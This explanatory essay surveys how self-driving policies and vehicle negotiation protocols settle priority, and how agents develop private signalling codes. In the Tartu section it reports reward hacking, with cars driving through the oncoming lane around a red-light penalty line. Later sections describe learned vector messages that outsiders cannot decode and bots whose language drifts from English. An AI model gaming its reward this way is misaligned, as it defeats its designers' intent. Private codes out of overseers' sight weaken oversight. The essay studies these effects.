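In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) repeated a training run 20 times with the same rewards and training method. Ten cars moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another car. In some runs all the cars learned to drive on the left, and in others they all learned to drive on the right. A single run therefore cannot show which of its habits another run would reverse.

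The researchers also had to phase in the collision penalty over the first half of training, because otherwise the cars could get stuck in a habit of never moving. Similarly, a heavier crash penalty made both cars on the narrow street more likely to wait.

### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of loop on a far larger scale at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. One full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate the cost at under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the full run.

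The reward had nine terms. Cars gained points for reaching their goals, making progress, and staying aligned with the lane and near its centre. They lost points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line on red. A small time penalty applied only while a car was moving or accelerating, which made cars more willing to wait. The map gave each lane a direction and the reward penalised driving against it, so the designers, not self-play, determined which side of the road cars used.

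Gigaflow's designers also capped red lights at 10 seconds in training so that cars would do better by obeying them. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and Gigaflow's discount took about 3% off a reward for every 10 seconds of delay. A two-minute red light would therefore reduce the value of a car's later rewards by about a third, and running the light might earn more even after the penalty. The designers report that the policy still handled much longer red lights in tests.

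The simulator drew most of each car's reward weights at random, so some cars were penalized heavily for collisions and others hardly at all. Each car could observe its own weights but not those of other cars. Most drove sensibly, some ran red lights, and a very few drove against the traffic. Up to 5% of cars occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason. A policy in this traffic can't rely on every other car following a convention, and has to respond to what they actually do.

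Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that zipper merges, orderly use of crowded roundabouts and ways out of gridlock all emerged without being specifically rewarded. In one merging test, an obstruction blocked all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million training steps (counting each car's steps separately), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 1 billion, they avoided each other, but only those nearest the open lane got through. After 100 billion, cars merged reliably from every lane.

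The fully trained cars averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). But the test was easier than the training. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, made the traffic lights regular, let each car decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and gave every car the heaviest collision penalty. All 50 cars in each world ran the same policy, so the figure measures how safely cautious copies drive among each other. The researchers compare it with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, who share the road with strangers.

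The policy also did well among cars that were not copies of itself. It was tested in 44,097 scenes taken from Waymo's recordings, with a simple car-following program driving the other vehicles. It had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. But such benchmarks provide little evidence about priority. nuPlan, one of the three on which Gigaflow set a record, does not count red-light violations in its scoring.

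### Sixty-three conflicts in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), of the University of Tartu in Estonia, looked more closely at who gives way. They want to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, so they trained one on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Each scene had 32 vehicles, a tenth of them parked, in a square 200 metres across, with pedestrians crossing on fixed paths. The reward closely followed Gigaflow's, including the random weights.

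The policy could observe stop lines, the marks on the map that show where a car on a side road should wait. The map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu. The researchers didn't want cars to stop at an empty junction, so they did not penalize crossing a line. They also did not reward yielding at the lines, because they had not found a general way to compute whether a car had yielded.

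They then staged 63 conflicts. In each, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road while another approached on a side road with a stop line, and the two would have collided if both had kept their speed. No cars collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases and the side-road car in only 41%.

When the researchers hid the stop lines and reran the conflicts, a different car yielded in only one case. In that case, the side-road car went first when the line was visible and waited when it was hidden. So there is no sign that the policy used the lines.

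The percentages correspond to 37 and 26 cases. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that the cars preferred the side road, but much stronger evidence that they had not learned to give the main road priority. They had learned to avoid each other, but they got no reward for yielding to the car with priority, so other factors determined which car went first. Calling this disobedience would be misleading, since nobody had given the policy the priority rule.

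It remains unclear what determined which car went first. The cars may share a consistent rule based on, say, distance or angle of approach. Or they may have no rule about priority and only respond to each other, so that when one happens to brake slightly earlier, the other takes the opening. A shared rule would be a convention, and an engineer could find it by varying one feature of the scene at a time.

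The reward may even have pushed slightly the wrong way, towards main-road cars giving way. The penalty for a collision was *C*(1 + 0.1*v*), where *C* was the car's collision weight and *v* its own speed in metres per second. That comes to about 2.4*C* for a car doing 50 km/h and 1.5*C* for one creeping out at 5 metres per second. Because the faster car would lose more, it is safer for both if that car waits. This is a conjecture that the study doesn't test, and it assumes the main-road car was usually the faster one.

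### Pedestrians, turning lanes and red lights

The same gap appeared at crosswalks. The car stopped for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb in 39% of 64 scenes. The researchers then had the pedestrian walk across on a fixed path. The car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of these scenes, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%, and passed behind in the remaining 71%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85%.

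Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision as well as stopping does and takes less time. The reward did not distinguish between the two. The policy's observations also did not label pedestrians, though it could have inferred which objects they were from their size and speed. Because the simulated pedestrians never reacted to cars, no convention could form between cars and pedestrians. A real pedestrian might step back, and a driver who expected that would learn to behave differently.

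Turning from the correct lane emerged much more reliably. The researchers staged 128 turns in which the car started in the wrong lane, and it changed lanes in time in all but one. For left turns, though, it usually changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn, which could alarm a human driver nearby.

The policy learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights. In the simulator, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost points for crossing it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars swung into that lane and drove around the end of the line into the junction. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

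The penalty weights help explain why this was advantageous. At the highest settings, a car lost 1 point for running a red light and about 0.025 points for every tenth of a second it faced the wrong way. It could therefore spend about four seconds in the oncoming lane before losing as many points as it would for running the light.

The manoeuvre was less common than the raw count of violations suggests. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator widely used for benchmarks. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction, but the Tartu simulator did not count it. The other 16%, or roughly 18 cases, were reward hacking.

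Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% occurred when the car had no one to yield to. In another 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle but not at the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

### Scale or reward design?

The Tartu policies scored far below Gigaflow on CARLA. The table compares Gigaflow's results on one set of CARLA routes with those of the better-studied of the two Tartu policies, which uses a type of neural network called a Transformer.

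| | Gigaflow | Tartu Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | about 6 million | 638,000 |
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 57 years |
| Training maps | variants of CARLA's maps | Tartu |
| Overall driving score (out of 100) | 93 | 29 |
| Route completed | 97% | 84% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Red-light violations | 0.01 | 2.20 |
| Stop-sign violations | 0.00 | 0.73 |

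(The last three rows are rates, and lower is better.)

The Tartu policy had about a tenth of the other policy's parameters and trained on less than a hundredth as much driving, but it hit other vehicles no more often on these routes. Collision rates were broadly similar across all three sets of CARLA routes that both groups used. The Tartu policy lost most of its points for breaking traffic rules. So a fairly small model with relatively little training seems able to learn a good deal of crash avoidance without also learning to obey signs and signals.

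Scale probably still matters for the harder cases. The Tartu Transformer collided in 2.20% of the scenes from Waymo's recordings, and Gigaflow in 0.43%. The Tartu cars also relied too much on other cars to cooperate. Sometimes one pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it, both braked, and neither then cleared the road, much like the robotaxis in Austin. Sisask and colleagues randomised the reward weights as Gigaflow did, but they don't mention training with cars that went temporarily blind or braked at random, which might have taught the policy to cope with uncooperative traffic.

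The red-light gap is harder to explain. Both groups penalised crossing a line on red, with weights in the same range. Gigaflow's penalty for driving the wrong way grew with speed, but at 10 metres per second it was nearly the same per second as Tartu's, using the weights from Gigaflow's 17.5-year test. Gigaflow may have done better because it trained for longer or because it trained on variants of the benchmark's maps, but the studies differed in both respects, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

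The Gigaflow paper leaves unclear whether its cars were penalized for running stop signs. The main text mentions such a penalty, but the appendix that defines each reward term lists only red lights. If the penalty existed, reward design could account for the whole difference. If there was no penalty, the cars learned to stop at signs for some other reason, which would be the best evidence so far that scale can produce an arbitrary rule.

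Results within the Tartu study suggest that scale is not a complete explanation. A second policy with a simpler network trained on 630 years of driving, eleven times as much as the Transformer, but completed only 56% of the same routes. Larger networks made little difference in early trials. However, the two policies differed in design as well as experience, and both had far less training than Gigaflow's 9,500 years.

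More training seems least likely to help with the 63 conflicts. All 63 ended without a crash, so the cars were already earning most of the available reward, and they got nothing extra for letting traffic on the main road go first. Longer training might make the cars quicker to agree on who goes, but the reward would still not favour the order set by the highway code. The Tartu cars could observe every nearby vehicle perfectly, and the experiments of Pal and colleagues suggest that worse perception might make the stop lines matter. Even then, the cars might learn that the car behind the line goes first.

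### Rules that someone has to write down

Specifying priority works, at least in simple settings. In *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues (2021) trained cars at junctions where priority depended on signs and on the rule that traffic from the right goes first. The simulator determined who had priority and coloured the other cars accordingly in each car's view. A car lost 1 point for hitting a car that had priority over it, and 0.5 for hitting one that should have yielded to it.

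On the narrow street, the same kind of change makes letting the car with priority go first the risk-dominant rule. If that car loses 5 in a crash instead of 10, the products used to test for risk dominance, which were equal before, become 22 for this rule and 12 for the opposite rule.

Capasso and colleagues then had all the cars reach the junction at nearly the same moment. Every car respected the right of way in 98.5% of episodes at a junction with three entry lanes, 99.0% with four, and 86.3% with eight. Each car's compliance fell less than the last figure suggests, because one infraction by any of up to eight cars counts against the whole episode. Self-play can teach a priority rule when the observations and the reward contain one.

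Newer systems also get much of their realism from what their designers specify. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without recordings of human behaviour. They kept Gigaflow's rewards for cars but doubled the penalty for collisions with pedestrians. Pedestrians lost points for walking in the road away from a crosswalk, and cyclists gained points for riding near the edge. On a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619. When all road users shared the same rewards and physics, SHRED's score fell to 0.604, below Gigaflow's.

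Some behaviour did emerge without a specific reward. As the researchers added pedestrians, the pedestrians increasingly moved in groups and in the same direction, although each pursued its own goal. But Chang and colleagues warn that right-of-way conventions and traffic rules may not emerge if the objectives leave them out, as happened in Tartu.

A driving policy can also be trained in simulation without self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training one car among recorded and rule-following traffic with training in which copies of the policy also drove up to ten of the other vehicles. Adding the copies did not consistently improve driving scores. A car trained without copies of itself has to fit in with the habits of the traffic around it, so it has far less scope to develop a new convention.

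Some rules are hard to write into the reward. The priority labels at the junctions worked because the simulator could compute them, but a computer cannot as easily score whether a car yielded properly or left a pedestrian enough room. For such rules, Sisask and colleagues suggest adding human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) added 30 minutes of recorded human driving, because pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions".

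## How do vehicles negotiate who does what?

Through self-play, the Tartu cars learned to avoid each other but did not learn which should go first. Cars that can exchange messages could settle that each time they meet, but they need a protocol for the exchange. Engineers can specify all or only part of that protocol, and a convention can form only where they leave the vehicles more than one workable option.

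### Four kinds of cooperation

The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), better known as J3216. The 2020 edition already named four kinds of cooperation, and SAE International (2021) gave examples of the first three:

- In status sharing (Class A), a vehicle or roadside device reports current facts, such as its position or the phase of a traffic light.
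- In intent sharing (Class B), it reports what it plans to do, such as the trajectory it will follow.
- In agreement seeking (Class C), vehicles exchange messages to settle on a joint plan, such as a coordinated merge.
- In prescriptive cooperation (Class D), a vehicle follows orders, but only in specific circumstances that its designers have provided for.

A merge directed by roadside equipment is an example of Class D. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes such a merge and gives a procedure for testing it in simulators and on test tracks.

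Only agreement seeking is negotiation in the ordinary sense, but sharing intentions can also determine who goes first. In *A Subsumption Scheme for Emergent Collaboration of Self-Driving Vehicles in Intersections*, Cherubini, Rosati Papini and colleagues (2024) simulated cars that broadcast their planned trajectories up to a certain time ahead, called the horizon. Other cars plan around each broadcast, so it works as a reservation. Two cars approached a crossroads at 50 km/h, and the researchers varied the difference between their arrival times in steps of 0.1 seconds. The car due first generally went first, and the other slowed just enough to leave a gap of about 1.5 seconds. When both were due at the same moment, both braked until small errors in speed control put one ahead.

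A third car, two seconds behind one of the others, sometimes changed the order. The planning software avoided braking when another car was close behind. The lone car therefore tended to wait for the pair, although nobody had written a rule that the longer queue goes first.

Cherubini and colleagues suggest that an ambulance could claim priority by broadcasting a longer horizon. By the same logic, a company whose cars all used long horizons might gain priority over other cars without any rule granting it.

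Agreement seeking needs messages that every manufacturer's cars can interpret. In the United States, SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) defines such messages and the vehicle-to-vehicle protocols for exchanging them. Europe has moved more slowly. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, is a preparatory study for a standard. In January 2026, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) applied the European messages to one car cutting in front of another, but still described the standard as ongoing. Even a finished standard would probably let each manufacturer decide when its cars should agree to a request.

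### One left turn, message by message

Ekenstedt (2019), in *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems*, specifies that decision too. The thesis extends a protocol by António Casimiro and Elad Schiller. Suppose a car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, which has priority under the traffic rules. The exchange goes like this:

1. An online service works out which cars have priority over the turning car and could reach the junction in time to conflict with it. The turning car fetches this list, called its membership. If the list rests on old data, the car waits for a new one.
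2. The turning car sends a request to every car on the list and starts a timer, set to twice the longest delay that the protocol allows for a message.
3. Each recipient estimates when the two cars would occupy the junction, with a safety margin that is larger the further off their arrival is. It grants the request if the two periods don't overlap and it is neither crossing the junction itself nor already committed to another car. Otherwise it denies the request. If the recipient has a request of its own pending, the earlier request takes precedence.
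4. If every car on the list grants the request, the turning car goes. If any car denies it, the turning car withdraws the request by sending a release message, and tries again after a short wait.
5. If a reply is still missing when the timer runs out, the turning car also sends a release, waits and tries again.
6. Once it has left the junction, the turning car sends a final release, and the cars that gave way can proceed.

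If two requests carry the same time, the car with the lower identification number takes precedence. Like "uphill first" on the narrow street, this rule is arbitrary but works because both cars can tell which of them it favors.

A grant reverses the usual priority. The oncoming car has to stay out of the junction until the turning car has left it, however long that takes. In the original protocol, grants expired after a fixed time, so if the turning car stalled halfway across, another car could get permission to enter the junction while the stalled car was still there.

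### When messages get lost

Suppose the oncoming car sends the turning car a grant. It can't verify that the grant arrived, so it might wait for a confirmation. But the turning car can't verify that its confirmation arrived, and each further message leaves its sender with the same problem. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only through messengers the enemy may capture.

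No exchange of messages can remove the doubt completely. Suppose an exchange guaranteed that two cars' actions would match whichever messages got lost. The car that sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so that car acts the same either way. To match, the receiver must also act the same either way, so the cars could do without the last message. The same argument applies to each earlier message, so only a plan that both cars had before they met can guarantee matching actions.

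Repeating a message helps in practice. If each copy has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost, five copies will all be lost only once in 100,000 attempts. But losses are often not independent, because a lorry that blocks the first copy may well block the other four.

Ekenstedt's protocol handles the remaining doubt with a safe default. The turning car waits unless it has every grant, and the oncoming car gives way from the moment it sends one. The cars can still be out of step, but only in ways that cost time:

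| Lost message | Turning car | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Waits, then tries again | Drives on |
| Denial | Waits, then tries again | Drives on |
| Grant | Waits, then tries again | Also waits |
| Final release | Has already left | Waits until position data show that the junction is clear |

In the game on the narrow street, the default replaces a possible −10 with a 0 but makes the cars wait more. Ekenstedt proved that the cars follow the rules for requests and grants no matter how many messages are lost, but that they eventually get across only if messages arrive on time.

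Ekenstedt also simulated the left turn under 13 sets of conditions, each with 29 starting positions, and ran each of the 377 cases ten times. A program that inferred the other car's intentions from its movements, and braked when the risk looked high, had at least one collision in 47 cases. The protocol alone had at least one collision in one case, and the program and protocol together did in three. In 261 of the cases, the turning car lost its connection for up to two seconds, and the protocol alone had no collisions in these.

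The protocol's one collision occurred when the turning car ignored priority while still sending the required messages. The guarantees assume that every car follows the protocol. A car without the software would not appear on the list, so the other cars would not request permission from it.

### Negotiating goals

The left turn involves one junction for a few seconds, but vehicles could also negotiate their broader goals, such as how urgent each trip is, which route to take, how fast to travel or whether to move as a group. IBM's *Managing synchronized movement of a set of vehicles*, a patent granted in August 2021, proposes a way to do this in traffic jams. The patent contains no test results, and there is no sign that anyone has deployed the system.

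In a queue, each car starts a little after the one ahead, and the delays add up towards the back. In an IBM patent, the cars instead form a coalition that moves as one. Each car has parameters, such as its braking distance, and goals, such as reaching a destination or braking as little as possible. A benefit function rates every coalition the car could join, as well as staying alone, and the car chooses the option with the highest rating. Under the patent's definition, a coalition is stable if no member has an incentive to leave, which resembles an equilibrium.

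The members then agree on common goals and parameters, synchronise their clocks and divide up the work. In the patent's example, one car maps the surroundings, a second plots the coalition's trajectory, a third computes the coalition's acceleration and a fourth issues the commands. The cars choose a shared starting time late enough for every message to arrive and every car to get ready, so that they set off together.

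This design has a safe default too. Each car keeps its own safety unit, which can override the coalition if, say, the gap ahead becomes too small. If one car stops communicating, the coalition breaks up and every car drives itself again.

Goals are harder to verify than manoeuvres. A car's sensors can check where another car is, but not how urgent its passenger's trip is. If the more urgent trip always went first, every car would save time by reporting an emergency, and once they all did, the reports would be useless. A single operator could program its cars to report truthfully to each other, but rival companies would have a reason to exaggerate how urgent their trips are. IBM's cars sign their messages cryptographically, which proves who sent a report but not that the report is true.

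### Negotiating in ordinary language

A fixed protocol can carry only the requests its designers foresaw. In *CoLMDriver* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues let cars negotiate in ordinary language instead. A fast program drives the car continuously while a small language model negotiates alongside it, in these steps:

1. Each car broadcasts its planned path as a series of waypoints, the positions it expects to reach at set times. Cars whose paths could conflict form a group, together with any cars that could conflict with those.
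2. The cars take turns to send short messages. Each car's model receives the group's positions, speeds and intentions, along with the conversation so far. It writes what the car will do, what it requests of the others, or a reply.
3. A critic, running on one of the cars, condenses the conversation into an intention for each car, such as going straight or slowing down. Each car's planner converts its intention into waypoints and broadcasts them.
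4. The critic scores the plan for safety, efficiency and consensus. A formula computes safety and efficiency from the waypoints, so these scores depend on where the cars would go and not on how persuasive the messages were. A language model judges consensus, meaning whether every car is willing to carry out the plan.
5. If a score is too low, the critic's comments go into the next round. The negotiation ends when the critic finds that the cars agree.
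6. A neural network combines each car's final intention with a map of the occupied space around it, and outputs 20 waypoints covering the next four seconds. A control program turns these into steering, throttle and braking.

Liu and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator on InterDrive, a benchmark they built in which two to eight cars have conflicting routes. They also tested versions with parts removed. Without negotiation, the cars completed 13% of tasks without a fault. When they negotiated without first forming groups, they kept stopping and completed none. Adding grouping raised the rate to 65%, and adding the critic raised it to 80%.

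### Several plans instead of one

Each car in CoLMDriver puts forward a single plan per round, so two cars can get stuck if both models keep expecting the other to yield. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoLMIN*, kept CoLMDriver's low-level control and changed the negotiation. In each round, the language model now proposes several plans, each covering all the cars involved. The evaluator gives each plan a total score:

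score = 0.5 × safety + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.3 × consensus

The negotiation ends when a plan reaches 0.85, or after three rounds. If every plan in a round falls short, one module suggests corrections, such as yielding when the safety score is low. If the negotiation goes on too long, a second module checks the negotiation history for cars that repeat a poor proposal or report unjustified confidence. Compared with a baseline, these changes raised the share of negotiations that reached agreement from 34% to 86%.

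The table shows the share of InterDrive tasks completed without a fault in runs without pedestrians or cyclists. Liu and colleagues built the rule-based system from ordinary traffic norms.

| | Rule-based | CoLMDriver | CoLMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing junctions | 72% | 72% | 78% |
| Merging | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Changing lanes | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| All tasks | 72% | 80% | 81% |

CoLMDriver did no better than the rules at junctions, and its clearest advantage was in changing lanes. Traffic rules may decide less about lane changes, which would leave more to negotiation. But the published figures imply that there were only eight lane-changing tasks, and that the three systems completed about two, four and five of them.

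CoLMDriver's overall result also looks too high. For every other system in the comparison, the overall driving score, which combines progress with safety, is the average of the three groups' scores, weighted 18, 20 and 8. Calculated the same way, CoLMDriver's driving score is 85.1, not the reported 88.5, and its success rate is 77%. CoLMIN, with a driving score of 90.1, would then lead by about five points, not the 1.6 that Huang and colleagues report.

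Negotiation also takes time, an average of 9.5 seconds in CoLMIN. A car at 50 km/h covers about 130 metres in that time. The driving program keeps control while the models negotiate, but the cars have to detect a conflict early or slow down. On the merging tasks, accounting for the models' response time lowered the driving score by 6.6% for CoLMDriver and about 3% for CoLMIN.

CoLMIN's scoring lets other qualities make up for a lack of safety. A plan with perfect efficiency and consensus passes with a safety score of only 0.7. If no plan passes within three rounds, the cars follow the best one. They probably end up following failing plans fairly often. A plan needs an efficiency score of at least 0.25 to pass, but in one check the final plans' efficiency scores averaged 0.20, so at least a fifth of them fell short.

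When cars fail to agree, Ekenstedt's protocol makes them wait, while CoLMIN has them act on a plan that some may not have accepted. Neither language-model study reports testing with lost messages. If one car missed the final plan, the others could already be driving on the assumption that it would yield.

### Where a convention could grow

| Design | Fixed by the designers | Left to the vehicles |
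|---|---|---|
| Ekenstedt | Messages, default priority, conditions for a grant, tie-break | Very little |
| Cherubini and colleagues | What to broadcast and how to plan around other cars | The order of crossing |
| IBM | How to form, run and leave a coalition | Who joins, and the common goals |
| Liu and colleagues | Who negotiates, turn-taking, how to score a plan | Who yields, for what reasons, and in what words |
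| Huang and colleagues | The same, plus score weights, a pass mark and a round limit | The same, with several plans to choose from |

Ekenstedt's protocol leaves almost no room for a convention to form, because the designers specified even how to break ties. If a manufacturer replaced the fixed test for granting a request with a learned policy, its cars might come to grant requests from buses more readily than requests from vans, for example.

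The language-model systems leave far more for the cars to negotiate, but the cars don't remember earlier negotiations, so precedent can't build up as it does in Young's model. Regular habits could still appear, because all the cars run the same model and share its biases, as the agents in the naming game did.

Such a habit could form around the order in which the cars send their messages. The first car to write might usually claim priority, and the others might yield. Every car in the group knows the order, so it could serve the same purpose as the slope on the narrow street. Neither study reports whether cars that write earlier also go first more often, but an engineer could test this by rerunning the same conflicts with the message order shuffled.

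If cars remembered past negotiations and which messages had worked, habits like this could accumulate. The cars could also come to share phrases, including some whose meaning their designers never specified.

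## How do vehicles come to share a vocabulary of their own?

Two vehicles that start with no common language can give a message a meaning without anyone defining it. David Lewis introduced a game in 1969 to explain how. In a road version of the game, a car is stuck behind a lorry. The lorry's sensors can detect whether the oncoming lane is clear or blocked, but the car's cannot. The lorry lights one of two lamps, A or B, and the car then either passes or stays back. Both vehicles score a point if the car passes when the lane is clear or stays back when it is blocked.

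At first the lamps mean nothing. Lamp A could mean clear and lamp B blocked, or the reverse, and either code would work perfectly. Nothing in the game favours one over the other, so whichever code the vehicles adopt is a convention. They may also have no code. If the lorry picks lamps at random and the car ignores them, neither vehicle can do better by changing its behaviour alone, even though the car is right only half the time when both states are equally common.

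### How chance picks a code

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, analysed a learning rule simple enough to follow by hand. The lorry has one urn for each state of the road, each starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The car has one urn for each lamp, each starting with one ball marked "pass" and one marked "stay". The lorry draws a ball from the urn for the current state and lights the matching lamp. The car draws from the urn for that lamp and does what the ball says. Each vehicle then returns its ball to its urn and, if they succeeded, adds another of the same kind.

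Here is one way the first rounds might go:

| Round | Lane | Lamp | Car | Result | Chance that the next signal works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 50% |
| 1 | Blocked | A | Stays | Success | 51% |
| 2 | Clear | B | Passes | Success | 56% |
| 3 | Blocked | B | Passes | Failure | 56% |
| 4 | Blocked | A | Stays | Success | 59% |

The last column follows from a formula in the proof:

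chance of success = ½ + *Q*²/(2*D*)

*D* is the product of the numbers of balls in the four urns. *Q* is the number of A balls in the "clear" urn times the number of B balls in the "blocked" urn, minus the number of B balls in the "clear" urn times the number of A balls in the "blocked" urn. After round 4, *Q* is 1 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −5 and *D* is 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 144, which gives 59%.

The sign of *Q* shows which code is ahead. Here it is negative, so A is coming to stand for "blocked". Argiento and colleagues showed that, on average, further rounds strengthen whichever code is ahead. They proved that the success rate approaches 100% and that each code wins with probability one half. Early rounds matter most, because one extra ball changes the odds less as the urns fill up. If the lorry had happened to light lamp B in round 1 and the car had still stayed back, the opposite code would have gone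 ahead.

### Codes that work badly

The proof assumes that the two states are equally common, but on most roads hazards are rare. Simulations by Argiento and colleagues suggest that the receiver can then learn to ignore the signal and always choose the action that suits the more common state. If the lane is clear 95% of the time, a car that always passes is right 95% of the time and risks a head-on crash the other 5%. The urn model doesn't penalize failure, which makes this outcome more likely. Barrett (2006) found that learning rules that also punish failure make ambiguous codes less common and can eliminate them. Penalizing crashes heavily could therefore help a warning signal form.

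With a third state, learning can also settle on an imperfect code. Suppose the lane can be clear, blocked by a slow cyclist or blocked by an oncoming car, and the lorry has three lamps. One lamp can come to stand for both hazards while the other two both mean "clear". If the states are equally common, the car then chooses correctly only two-thirds of the time, even though three lamps are enough for a perfect code. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) extended the proof to any number of states and signals, and its result allows learning to end in codes like this one.

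### One code, synonyms or dialects

In a larger population, the outcome depends on which agents meet each other. Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, simulated 10,000 agents that had to find words for ten objects. In each encounter, a speaker chose a word for an object and a hearer guessed the object. If the guess was right, both agents gave that pairing more weight. A word with twice the weight was four times as likely to be chosen, so early differences in weight grew quickly.

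When any agent could meet any other and they had 50 words to choose from, the population settled on one word per object and almost every message succeeded. With only 20 to 40 words, some objects kept several words, which does little harm, but some words also stood for several objects, which causes mistakes.

When agents on a grid met only their immediate neighbours, local dialects formed as patches of agents settled on their own words. After that, the patches hardly changed. In a simpler version with one object, 100,000 agents on a random network agreed on a word if they had ten partners on average, but not if they had two or three.

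Passaro and colleagues' language-model agents usually did reach agreement on sparse networks, but more slowly. Memory probably explains the difference. Those agents chose words based on their last few encounters, whereas Lipowska and Lipowski's agents added up weights over their whole history, so an agent that had used a word a thousand times was very unlikely to switch.

Replacing a few agents with blank ones helped. When each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being replaced every time its turn came to speak, the fully connected population found a nearly one-to-one code even with 30 words, and the patches on the grid steadily merged. Cars in a robotaxi fleet usually all run the same trained network, so dialects seem more likely to form between companies or software versions than between individual cars.

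### Messages made of numbers

Cars that learn to communicate in simulation don't have to choose from a list of words. Bhalla, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, in *Deep Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, put at least two cooperating cars on an endless highway with an aggressive one. Each cooperating car could sense only the nearest car and got no information about whether it was the aggressive one. Training worked like this:

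1. A message network in each car turned what the car sensed into a two-byte code, one of 65,536 possibilities, and sent it to the others.
2. A policy network combined the codes the car received with its own observation, and chose its steering and acceleration.
3. The car earned more reward the further it was from the nearest car, and lost a large amount for a crash. It earned nothing for communicating.
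4. The training algorithm adjusted the policy networks. It also traced their errors back through the messages and adjusted the networks that had sent them.

A code took on whatever meaning helped the receiving cars drive. When the researchers replaced the messages with random noise after training, the average total reward fell from 746.8 to 319.07. The cars had come to depend on the messages, though part of the drop may have come from receivers acting on false ones. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a stricter audit, which separates the benefit of receiving any message from the benefit of its content.

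Bhalla and colleagues found that messages shared more information with the receiver's next action (0.41) than with the sender's (0.18), so it would be hard to work out the code by watching the sender.

### Why an outsider can't join in

Other systems send a vector, a list of numbers taken from inside the sender's neural network. A vector allows infinitely many perfect codes, whereas the lamps allowed two. Suppose the sender produces a vector *m* and the receiver first multiplies it by a table of weights *W*. If every message is scrambled with some reversible transformation *R* and the receiver's weights are changed to *WR*⁻¹, the receiver computes *WR*⁻¹*Rm*, which equals *Wm*. The cars drive exactly as before although every message looks different, and nothing about the road determines which version a fleet ends up with.

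An outsider who records the messages therefore cannot look up what they mean. According to *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), translating such private codes into natural language remains unreliable. To use the code, another company's car would need matching networks or would have to train alongside the fleet.

If two cars' messages have incompatible formats, the software will probably reject them, and engineers will notice the problem. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, worry more about what they call silent failures, in which the receiving car misinterprets the scene but its software reports no error. Two cars can run networks of the same design, trained on slightly different data, and produce vectors that fit each other's software but differ subtly in meaning. A car that missed its fleet's latest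 update could cause the same problem. Two methods, HEAL and STAMP, translate between different cars' vectors, but Gao and colleagues consider them complex to train and maintain.

Sharing a code can also change how agents perceive their surroundings. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which agents developed stronger representations of the features their messages distinguished, and the internal representations of communicating partners grew more alike. Cars that train together might therefore sort road scenes into categories that people don't use.

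### When agents start from English

Even agents trained on human text tend to move away from the way people use words if they are then rewarded only for task success. Researchers call this language drift.

The best-known case involved negotiation bots at Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained bots to divide a few books, hats and balls between them. Each bot had its own private values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against another bot, with their score as the reward. When the training updated both bots, their language diverged from English, so the researchers kept one bot fixed. After every four updates based on reward, they also made one based on the human dialogues.

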